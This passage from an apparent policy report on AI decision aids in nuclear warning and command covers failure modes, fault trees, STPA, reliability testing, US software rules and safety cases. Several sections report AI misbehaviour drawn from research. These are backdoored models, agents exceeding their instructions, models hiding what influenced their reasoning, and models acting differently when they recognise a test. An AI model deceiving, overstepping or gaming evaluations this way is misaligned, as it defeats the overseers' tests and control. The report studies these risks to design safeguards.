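Finally, the people who handle the warning need permission to wait. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the resulting attack. Five seconds might be enough to spot an obvious mistake on a battlefield, but not to question a nuclear warning. It would be better to base the minimum wait on when new evidence is due. The instructions could require staff to wait for the next independent sensor report before recommending a launch, and state when it should arrive.

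A fixed delay is a disadvantage for a state that expects to lose its missiles or its leader within minutes, and an opponent who learned of the rule could plan an attack around it. Such a state could shorten the delay, but its leader would then have to decide on unconfirmed evidence. It could instead make its forces and chain of succession more likely to survive, but that takes years and has to be done before a crisis.

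## Failure modes: how errors arise, spread and meet an opponent's systems

Extra time and independent sensors help staff catch an error only if they know what to look for. A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, such as a frozen screen or a wrong label. If examiners list a decision aid's failure modes in advance, they can check whether anyone would notice each one and could limit the harm.

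Some failures begin with a broken part, like the chip that put random twos into American warning messages in June 1980, but a system can also do harm while every part works as designed. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. When it unfolded its legs during the descent, sensors on the legs produced false signals. The landing software's engineers had been told that such signals meant a touchdown, so the software shut off the engines. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The legs and the software both met their specifications, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

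*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes a hypothetical case in which a planner tells an AI tool to maximise the chance of destroying one target. The tool does so, but its plan raises a cloud of dust and fallout that disrupts other missions nearby. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to harm. Even thorough tests of each part on its own will not find such failures.

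### What can go wrong, and who would notice

The examples in this table are hypothetical. McDonnell and colleagues suggested those about lost sensor links, the word "likely" and fading skills.

| What happens | Who would notice | How fast | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid stops working during an attack warning | Everyone who uses it | At once | A manual procedure that crews still practise |
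| An update makes the aid slightly worse at recognising one type of missile | A tester who reruns old cases, or nobody | Weeks or months | Comparing both versions before the switch, and keeping the old one ready |
| An intruder alters the aid so that it misleads only in certain conditions | Possibly nobody | Perhaps not before a crisis | Sensor data that reach staff by another route |
| An agent sent to repair a data link also changes the settings of a warning feed | Network staff, if the agent cannot edit the log | Seconds to days | Permissions that the agent cannot change |
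| Links to several sensors fail, and the aid reports a likely attack | Staff with a direct line to the sensor sites | Minutes | Calling the sites before raising the alert |
| The aid calls an attack "likely", meaning over 50%, and the leader takes it to mean nearly certain | An adviser who asks for the number | Minutes, or never | Showing the number and what it refers to |
| Staff lose the skill to work without the aid | Trainers who switch it off in an exercise | Years | Regular exercises without it |

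An aid that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. That may be tolerable if those hours occur at random, but the attack that makes the aid necessary may also cut its power and data links. Leveson and Thomas describe a civil example from 2013, when an aircraft's battery malfunctioned, producing smoke and cutting power to the system that should have cleared it.

A decline in recognising one type of launch after an update is harder to notice because the average may improve. Suppose the old version of an aid recognises 950 of 1,000 recorded launches and the new version recognises 960. Of the 50 launches that came from submarines, the old version recognises 45 and the new one only 35. A report that gives only the totals would show an improvement.

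An update can also make an aid more capable than its safeguards allow for. Staff procedures for a model that summarises reports may not suit a later version that can also search networks and send messages. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that the system must detect when a model outgrows its safeguards, and then either strengthen them or restrict what the model does.

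A compromised aid is more dangerous than a sound aid fed corrupt data, because the attacker may be able to falsify its records as well as its answers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, report that researchers have planted backdoors in AI models experimentally, and that these can survive standard safety measures, including attempts by friendly teams to trigger them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider backdoors a plausible danger for military tools but cite no case of one in such a tool.

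An AI agent can exceed its instructions even when no intruder has interfered with it. If it is told to restore a communications link, it might restart a router that also carries warning data. AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted beyond their instructions. Written instructions alone are therefore a weak safeguard. An agent that has permission to read the router's settings but not to change them will do much less damage if it makes a bad decision.

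### How an error spreads

In a cascade, an error in one system causes errors in the systems that depend on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Cotton of STRATCOM said in 2024 that research is needed to map the cascading risks AI could bring to nuclear decisions.

Suppose a rival keeps three missile submarines in one port. After a storm, a satellite image shows three empty piers. The crews have moved the submarines into covered docks, but a fusion tool that combines the image with radio intercepts estimates a 60% chance that each one has gone to sea. The error is modest, and the 60% figure still shows the uncertainty.

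The tool estimates a 60% chance that each submarine is at sea. Its map shows only the most likely position of each, so it places all three at sea. A language model turns the map into a written assessment: "The rival has sent its three missile submarines to sea." If the three estimates are independent, the chance that this is true is 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). It could be as high as 60% if a single order explains all three empty piers. Nobody has worked out which figure is closer, because the map left out the percentages.

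A third tool prepares a list of options and treats the assessment as fact. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in about eight minutes, so the tool puts "send the bombers to other airfields" first and marks "wait for more evidence" as dangerous. The leader sees a ranked list that cites a finished intelligence assessment, with no sign that it began with three guesses only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

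Human analysts drop caveats too, but one of them might ask a colleague how reliable the map is. Linked tools can pass on the error within seconds unless their designers make them pass on the uncertainty as well. The option tool could also run once with the submarines at sea and once with them in port. If the same option ranks first both times, the uncertainty hardly matters. If not, the leader needs to know that the choice depends on where the submarines are. Testing this way gets harder as doubtful facts accumulate. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, and staff would have to choose which ones to run.

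McDonnell and colleagues imagine a similar chain, in which one tool gives too much weight to routine changes in a rival's forces and its output feeds another tool that warns the leader. Shanahan fears that once many models are linked, small errors could have disproportionately large effects and the models together might behave in ways nobody programmed. Neither source cites a real case from an AI tool in nuclear command. But cascades through ordinary software and procedures are well documented, including the false alarm of June 1980.

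### Normal accidents and their critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have such accidents. His normal accident theory, developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to intervene.

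Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have prevented. By "normal" he meant that the accident follows from the design, not that it happens often. He thought people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

On this view, more safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

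High-reliability researchers responded by citing the safety records of aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams. They credited these records to four habits. Everyone in these organisations agrees that safety matters as much as performance. Staff at the lowest level can act in an emergency, within a clear chain of command. The organisations learn from near misses and imagined accidents, and duplicate important equipment and checks.

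Dulac and colleagues argue that these examples do not refute Perrow, because the systems are fairly simple and loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the links between its parts.

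Perrow's theory implies that a state should be very reluctant to add AI to nuclear warning and decision systems. Adding another AI to check the first could even make matters worse. The high-reliability researchers are more hopeful about what training and vigilance can achieve, but the crews they described knew almost everything technical about their work, and no crew knows a machine-learning model that well.

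The criticism by Dulac and colleagues leads to a more practical test based on the connections a tool adds or removes. A tool with its own screen is more loosely coupled to the rest of the system than one that sends its output straight to another program. A simple classifier that replaces three old programs might even reduce complexity.

On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. A warning centre could similarly let any officer take an AI aid out of use, while requiring several people to agree before raising an alert. The comparison is limited because aborting a landing is nearly always safe, whereas switching off a working aid during a real attack is not.

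### Fault trees

An invented example can help compare two of the methods engineers use to find failures before they happen. A warning aid reads satellite and radar data and shows alerts to a duty officer, who can pass an alert to a conference or hold it back while checking the sensors.

Unlike an event tree, a fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Ericson (1999) records that H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed the method in the early 1960s to evaluate the launch control system of the American Minuteman nuclear missile. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that the tree joins causes with two main kinds of "gate". Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them must occur.

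The top event in this fault tree is the officer passing on a false alert. This happens only if the aid shows a false alert and the officer fails to catch it, so an AND gate joins the two. Below the false alert, an OR gate joins three causes, with invented yearly chances: bad sensor data (2%), a model error on good data (5%) and test data in the live display (1%). Together they give about an 8% chance of a false alert each year. If the officer misses one false alert in ten, the chance of passing one on is about 0.8% a year, or about once in 125 years.

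According to the tree, halving the model's errors would reduce the final figure to about 0.55%, while removing the test data entirely would reduce it only to about 0.7%.

Multiplying the probability that the aid errs by the probability that the officer's check fails assumes, as in an event tree, that the two are independent. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. An analyst can add a shared cause like this to a fault tree only if they have thought of it.

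Specialists disagree about how well fault trees deal with software and people. Ericson says fault trees cover both, along with procedures and timing. Leveson and Thomas object that software and people do not fail at random, so they do not have failure rates the way valves do. Both positions have some merit. An analyst can write "model error" in a box and may get a rough number for it from tests on recorded launches, but will not find a mistaken assumption about what the model should do this way.

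An unwelcome risk estimate can also deter an organization from making more of them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from calculating such risks until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

An analyst using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control instead of broken parts. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then maps who controls what and what information each controller receives. The analyst next lists the ways each action could be unsafe, and finally works out why somebody might act that way. For the invented aid, the losses are a war started by mistake and a real attack that the leader learns of too late. The table applies STPA's four types of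 unsafe action to the officer's task of passing alerts to the conference.

| How the action can be unsafe | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Holds back a real alert |
| Taken when it causes harm | Passes on a false alert |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Passes on an alert before checking the sensors |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops sending updates before the radar report arrives |

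The analyst then asks why an officer might pass on a false alert even though every component works as designed. Suppose the radar pauses for a few minutes each night for calibration. The aid's designers wanted a steady display, so the aid fills any gap with the last reading. One night the radar pauses while tracking a harmless satellite. The early-warning satellites then detect a fire near the frozen radar track. The two sensors appear to agree, so the officer passes on the alert.

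The radar, the aid and the officer have all followed their instructions, so a fault tree built from component failures would probably miss this problem. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2023) explains the Mars lander's crash in the same way. False feedback produced a false belief, which led to an unsafe command. Once the analyst has found the problem, the remedy is simple. The display must show the age of every reading and must not count an old one as confirmation.

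STPA considers the worst case, so it does not show how often the frozen track is likely to mislead an officer. Its diagram of who controls what also does not usually show where equipment is, so analysts could miss that two supposedly independent data lines run through the same trench, where one fire or one digger could cut both.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. Both are leading advocates of the method, and some of the evidence comes from workshops on STPA itself. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes more specific support from a pilot study at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study concerned the reliability of Google's services, a very different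 problem from missile warning.

Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around what its designers can control. This is sensible for a brake or a reactor, but in nuclear warning it would leave the rival's sensors, software and commanders outside that boundary, even though they may react to everything the state does.

### When two states' tools react to each other

Suppose State A fears a strike and moves its mobile missiles out of their base to protect them. State B's warning tool classifies the move as preparation for an attack, so B sends more submarines to sea. A's tool classifies that as preparation for an attack too. It may have predicted B's response, which would then look like proof that the tool was right. Both tools could have passed every test when tested separately.

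Whether a crisis grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If one side raises its readiness by 10 points on some scale, and each side then responds with 80% of the other's last increase, the increases are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the crisis fades. If each side responds with 120%, the increases are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, and the crisis grows. Decision-support tools that made every move look 50% more threatening would be enough to turn 80% into 120%. They could also shorten each round from a day to an hour, leaving less time for the two sides to talk by telephone.

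People have misread each other like this without AI. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger of an attack.

The idea that two AI tools would do the same is conjecture. McDonnell and colleagues base their analysis on published work and two one-day workshops, where experts discussed hypothetical forces of about 2035. Language models did escalate against each other in Payne's simulated crises, but the rules of those games favoured escalation. A good tool might also calm a crisis, for example by showing that A moves its missiles every autumn.

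A state could test for dangerous interactions between its tool and a rival's by having two teams play the two sides, each with its own tool, and comparing the results with games in which neither team has one. It would have to guess how the rival's tool works, so the test might reveal a danger but could not rule one out.

### Mixed nuclear and conventional networks

The danger increases when the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Suppose country A bombs a communications hub because it carries orders to country B's tanks. If the hub also carries orders to B's nuclear missiles, B may conclude that A is trying to disarm it. If B's leader then decides to use nuclear weapons, McDonnell and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, because the leader misunderstood what A was doing.

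Conventional and nuclear command networks overlap, and in the United States the overlap may grow. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's plan for linking its conventional command networks (CJADC2) includes integration with nuclear command "where appropriate". The plan would also give commanders AI software that suggests responses. Hays says that nuclear modernisation has to fit this plan, but warns against making nuclear safety and control a lower priority than other goals. He also points out that replacing analogue equipment with digital systems creates new openings for cyberattack.

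The Arms Control Association fears that planning software with poor code or data could give too little weight to escalation and lead to unintended strikes on an enemy's nuclear command sites. A database might list such a site as a tank headquarters and omit its nuclear role, much as old records reportedly omitted the school at Minab. Human planners can make the same mistake, but they might remember to ask a nuclear specialist. The other side might also mistake reconnaissance drones near missile launchers for armed ones. These scenarios involving AI tools are plausible but hypothetical.

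A planning tool could refer every proposed strike on a communications site to an expert on the rival's nuclear forces. This would catch some errors, but states keep many such sites secret, and the tool can't flag a nuclear role that nobody has discovered. The rival could reduce the danger by moving its nuclear communications to separate equipment, but that would be expensive and might show an attacker which equipment to target.

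### Believing that a rival has automated

A state's belief that its opponent has an AI tool can affect a crisis even if the tool doesn't exist. Shanahan warns that the perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command, or reducing human oversight, could be destabilising. If state B believes that state A's software can assess an attack and prepare a response within a minute, B may think it has to act before A's system does. B might let local commanders launch without waiting for the capital, which would raise the risk of unauthorised use.

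Such a belief would be hard to correct, because outsiders can count missile silos by satellite but cannot easily judge how well a piece of software works or how much its users rely on it. McDonnell and colleagues add that a leader might overrate his own side's AI and wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack would succeed.

The belief could also make leaders more careful. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a state with weaker technology might adopt a posture that makes nuclear use more likely if it is attacked. If all sides understood this, the danger might make them more cautious. But a system such as Perimeter can deter only an enemy who knows about it.

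No public evidence shows which effect would be stronger. A government can tell a rival that people still assess every warning, but the rival cannot inspect the software to check, and a later update could change how the system works.

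## Proof of reliability: what testing can and cannot show

A state cannot inspect a rival's software, but it can test its own decision aids by running them thousands of times and counting the failures. Even a test with no failures supports only a modest claim about how rarely an aid will fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails in a fraction p of cases. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, examiners can ask how bad the tool could be and still have had a 5% chance of doing so well:

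(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tool with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such series of trials. A single failure in the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

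For scale, the last column of the table assumes 1,622 trials a year, the number of missile display conferences NORAD held in 1979.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,622 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | About 10 weeks |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Nearly 2 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | More than 18 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 1,850 years |

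The rule holds only if the trials are independent and represent real use. A developer could take 100 recorded launches and make 300 versions of each by adding noise or cloud, for 30,000 trials. But if the tool's success depends mainly on the type of missile, all 300 versions of a launch will tend to pass or fail together. The 30,000 trials then count as only about 100 independent ones, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.01%.

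Unrepresentative trials can be just as misleading. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases in service is of an unfamiliar kind that the tool always gets wrong, and the test library contains no such cases. The tool could complete 30,000 trials without an error and still fail in service at least ten times as often as testers would infer from that result.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) already tries to make its weapons tests representative. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Peter Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Under this instruction, a flight test starts with an exercise version of the launch order where feasible, and over the long term the test weapons should be a true random sample of the deployed force. STRATCOM also grades the radio links between its launch-control aircraft and the missile silos, rating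 99% connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

Testing can support a reliability target of 99%, since 300 trials without a failure would be enough. But these tests measure whether an order gets through, not whether the leader had good reason to give it. Hayes also thinks the methods may overstate how well the command system would work in a war, and he calls the procedures for assessing AI reliability opaque.

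### The limits of testing very reliable software

Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can demonstrate extreme reliability by testing alone. One of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, discusses aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours for its most critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would require three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers about 34 years.

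Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no other information about the software, the chance that it will repeat a failure-free period of any given length is about even. On that evidence alone, a warning aid that has run for a year without a failure has about a 50% chance of running for a second year without one. A much higher estimate needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the engineers designed the aid.

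*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines possible shortcuts to testing. One is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then multiply the versions' failure rates. As in an event tree, this works only if the failures are independent, and confirming that would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

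A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already given reason to doubt that independence. They had 27 people each write a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

These results rule out extreme claims of reliability but not modest ones, which can still be useful. A clutter filter that makes a mistake once in 1,000 cases may be an improvement if staff can still see the readings it rejects. Examiners also have less to prove about any one tool if the state does not rely on it heavily.

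### What American nuclear rules demand of software

The United States relies on more than testing for the software in its nuclear weapons. The main public rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), in which "surety" covers safety, security and control. It requires officials to certify software before it is used in nuclear operations and to review it routinely afterwards.

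The US Department of Defense sets four surety standards for nuclear weapons systems. The first is that a weapon involved in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion. The second and third are that nobody may arm or launch a weapon deliberately without proper authority, or by mistake. The fourth once required only adequate security but now bars unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". Until that revision, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

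None of the four standards covers bad advice. If a president ordered a launch because a faulty warning aid indicated an attack that wasn't happening, the launch would still comply with all four, because the order came from the proper authority. The Pentagon refers to a separate directive for the safety and control of nuclear command itself. That directive's number has the prefix the Pentagon uses for secret documents, so outsiders can't tell whether it deals with decision aids.

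The detailed public requirements are in the Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). It applies to software that handles data to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon. For critical software, an organisation outside the developers' company must verify their work. The developers may not hire that organisation's former members for the same program for at least three years.

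The verification team does not show its tests to the developers, who therefore cannot tailor the software to pass them. The team should also compile its own copy of the program and compare it, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered. For the most critical software, the team must search for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes.

A decision aid could fall outside these rules. Aircraft mission-planning software does not need certification, because the operator "establishes human intent" by entering the target data into the weapon system. An AI tool that recommended targets for an officer to enter might not need certification for the same reason, even if the officer just copied them from the screen.

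A requirement for verifying navigation software in weapon systems would be a good model for tools that combine warning data. If a weapon system uses two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, the sources may not need independent verification, but the software that merges them would probably need the strictest kind. By the same logic, a model that merges satellite and radar warnings would need closer examination than either sensor's own software.

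The next table applies some of the manual's requirements to a learned model. The manual counts data files as software, so it would presumably cover the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned.

| Demand | Can a learned model meet it? |
|---|---|
| A separate organisation verifies it with tests that the developers never see | Yes |
| The version in service is identical to the certified one | Yes, if the state holds its own copy |
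| The verification team can rebuild it from the original materials | Doubtful; retraining rarely produces identical weights |
| It cannot change its own instructions | Yes, if it stops learning before it enters service |
| The tests use data that represent real operations | For ordinary clutter and known launches, but not for an attack |
| Developers write it in Ada, C or C++ | The program that runs the model, yes; the weights are not in any programming language |
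| All source code is "intelligible and easily audited" | The program, yes; the weights, no |
| Developers trace every safety requirement down to the smallest unit of code | No |
| The software contains no unused code | Yes, but this shows very little |

The last row is an example of a demand that a model can meet without becoming safer. The manual's preferred way to find unused code is to check that tests run every statement in the program. A typical image classifier runs nearly the same statements on every picture, so a single picture of a cloud might be enough to pass, even though it wouldn't show how the classifier responds to a missile.

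The Air Force may relax or adapt such demands. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists met in 2025 to rewrite the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology. The Air Force could write separate rules for learned models, but dropping the demand for readable code without a replacement would remove one of the main ways to find a hidden flaw.

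### A numerical limit on risk

Saltini and Pan propose a rule that sets the required result and lets engineers decide how to achieve it. They borrow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a rule that requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. In 1986 the commission adopted a benchmark of this kind for reactors, under which there should be, on average, less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

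Under one proposal for nuclear command, states would first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They could then set a measurable limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The limit would apply to any mixture of AI and older technology, so it would not become obsolete when the technology changed.

Warhead design offers a precedent in its quantitative safety criteria, which an older Department of Defense manual mentions. Since 1968 American designers have had to keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. They rely partly on physical barriers, such as a part that reliably fails in a fire before the warhead can arm. Engineers can test such parts by burning them, but they can't test a president's judgement in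 the same way.

The lack of data is a serious objection to a limit for nuclear command. The United States has operated missile-warning radars for about 66 years without launching by mistake. By the rule of three, that record alone cannot rule out a risk as high as about 1 in 22 per year. Showing from experience that the proposed limit is met would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

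Analysts would therefore have to calculate the risk from a model such as an event tree, which can give a falsely precise answer. Suppose they expect one false threat a year and guess that automatic checks will miss 1 in 100, that operators will miss 1 in 100 of those, and that the leader will act on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The calculated risk is 1 in 10,000,000 a year, which is the proposed limit. If each of the three guesses is ten times too optimistic, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year.

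An opponent who adapts to the system can make even an accurately measured reliability figure useless. Tests might show that only 1 in 1,000 random decoys fools a classifier, but an opponent who discovers which one works can use it every time.

The limit at least forces a government to state its assumptions. Someone has to write down "1 in 1,000" for the leader, and an examiner can ask where the number came from. Saltini and Pan think the attempt would be worthwhile even if the lowest achievable risk turned out to be too high, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

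The reply justifies doing the calculation, but not treating the result as proof of safety. The numbers are more useful for comparing designs, since the same doubtful guess about the leader affects the estimate for each one. If adding an AI filter raises the calculated risk under every plausible set of guesses, the state has a strong reason to leave the filter out. Officials should publish the result as a range with its assumptions, because a single figure is too easy to quote without them.

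### Running the tool in parallel

In parallel running, a tool receives live data alongside the current system, but the people making decisions never see its output. Examiners later compare its answers with what the staff concluded and with what happened. The live data include unusual sunlight, debris and equipment faults that designers of a simulator might not think of. If events arrived at the rate NORAD saw in 1979, a year without a false alarm would put the upper limit on the tool's false-alarm rate at about 1 in 540 events.

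The developers should submit each output to the examiners before anyone knows the right answer. Otherwise the developers may be tempted to explain away a failure as a special case. They should also include quiet periods in the count, because a tool might raise alarms about events that the existing sensors never flagged.

A year of parallel running would almost certainly not include a nuclear attack, so it would provide little evidence about whether the tool would miss one, beyond how it handles ordinary missile launches. It also can't show how staff will use the tool, since they don't see it during the run. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo therefore recommends separate trials in realistic conditions, for example with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

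### Red teams

In a red-team exercise, specialists play the opponent and try to make the tool fail. The memo recommends simulating a wide range of known attacks and watching how the tool and its operators respond. Operators may notice a crude deception that fools the software, or believe a false output that a simple check would have exposed.

A red team can show that a tool has a weakness, but its failure to find one shows only that this team didn't succeed in the time it had. Examiners can't apply the rule of three to these results, because attackers choose cases they expect to work. Even 3,000 failed attempts by a red team don't show that a real opponent would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts.

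Red teams are most useful when they know a lot about the tool. A rival may have stolen its weights or studied a similar model for years, so testers who see only what the tool displays could underestimate how easily a rival could fool it. But a report on how to fool a nation's warning system would be valuable to an enemy, so the state would have to protect the report as carefully as the tool.

### Explanations and proofs

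An explanation can reveal a bad rule that happens to give the right answers. For example, software can highlight the parts of an infrared image that most affected a classifier's label. If it highlights a time stamp in the corner instead of the plume, the developers have found a serious fault.

The highlights can also be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of image classifiers, which destroyed what the models had learned. Some popular methods still produced highlights much like the originals. An officer could find such a picture convincing even though it depended very little on the model.

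Language models' written reasoning has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic inserted hints into test questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but examiners should use explanations to find faults, not to prove there are none.

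Formal proof gives much stronger assurance than testing, but about much narrower claims. An engineer can sometimes prove that no input within a defined range produces a certain output. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks for an experimental system designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, while a large language model has billions of weights.

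A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, such as "Changing every pixel by less than 1% does not change this label." "The tool recognises an attack" cannot be made that exact, because nobody can define in mathematical terms every sensor reading that an attack could produce.

A small program around the model is often easier to prove things about than the model itself. The Department of the Air Force suggests a small, single-purpose device that listens for regular "keep alive" messages from the main processor and deactivates all critical functions if the messages stop. A warning aid could have a similar guard that blocks any alert based on a reading more than 60 seconds old. Engineers could prove that the guard works regardless of how the model behaves.

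### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for one stated use. Whoever writes one must explain why a test result or a proof supports their claim. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

Suppose a state wants to use a filter to help duty officers recognise sunlit cloud and fires, while the raw readings stay on the screen. Part of the safety case might look like this:

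| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects fewer than 1 in 100 real launches of known missiles | 300 clean trials on separate launches that the developers had never seen | Most of the launches came from a few test sites |
| It correctly rejects at least half of ordinary clutter | A year of parallel running | The satellites' orbits or sensors have since changed |
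| Officers notice when it rejects a real launch | Exercises with deliberate errors | Officers become less alert after months without an error |
| The filter in service is the one that the examiners tested | A bit-for-bit comparison | Someone altered the training data before the tests |

The safety case depends as much on the stated use as on the evidence. If the state later wanted the filter to delete readings automatically, the third claim would no longer apply, because officers would not see what the filter had rejected. The safety case would then fail even if the test scores were unchanged.

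A safety case can also become paperwork written to defend a conclusion everyone has already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People could easily make the same assumption about a warning system with a long peacetime record.

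### Updates

Test results apply only to the version that the examiners tested. If the developers retrain a model, the count of clean trials strictly speaking goes back to zero, even if the changes seem small. Examiners can replay a library of recorded launches in hours, but repeating a year of parallel running takes another year, so a tool that changes every month will never build up such a record.

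Replaying the same recordings also becomes less informative. Developers learn something about the test from each failure that examiners report, and after ten rounds of corrections the tool may fit those recordings better than it fits new ones. Examiners need to keep some recordings back and add new ones after each test launch.

The Department of the Air Force does not allow continuous delivery, the frequent and largely automatic release of updates, for critical nuclear software. It may allow the practice for less critical software in the same weapon system, as long as data flow only from the critical software to the less critical software. Rebuilding critical software with different tools can require new verification even if nobody has edited the code.

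An update to a language model would be harder to define. New weights clearly count, but different instructions or new documents can also change its answers. Analysts might add documents every day, so the examiners could not repeat every test each time. They would have to decide in advance which changes suspend the tool's approval and which need only a short set of checks.

### Tools that recognise a test

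A newer problem with testing language models and agents is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

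Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, as Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere found (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it took fewer covert actions when it believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

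The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. None of this work concerned nuclear tools. A model may have learned to be more careful with text that looks like a test, without any plan to deceive. Whether or not the model plans to deceive, an examiner's trials then no longer represent real use.

Nuclear exercises could make the problem worse because staff usually mark exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real ones, and a language model that reads the messages can read the marking too. Removing the marking might make the test more realistic, but unmarked test data could cause a false alarm like the one in 1979. Examiners could run an isolated copy of the tool on unmarked messages, provided that its output could not reach the live network. Parallel running also helps because it uses real data, though mostly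 from quiet days.

### What examiners can establish now

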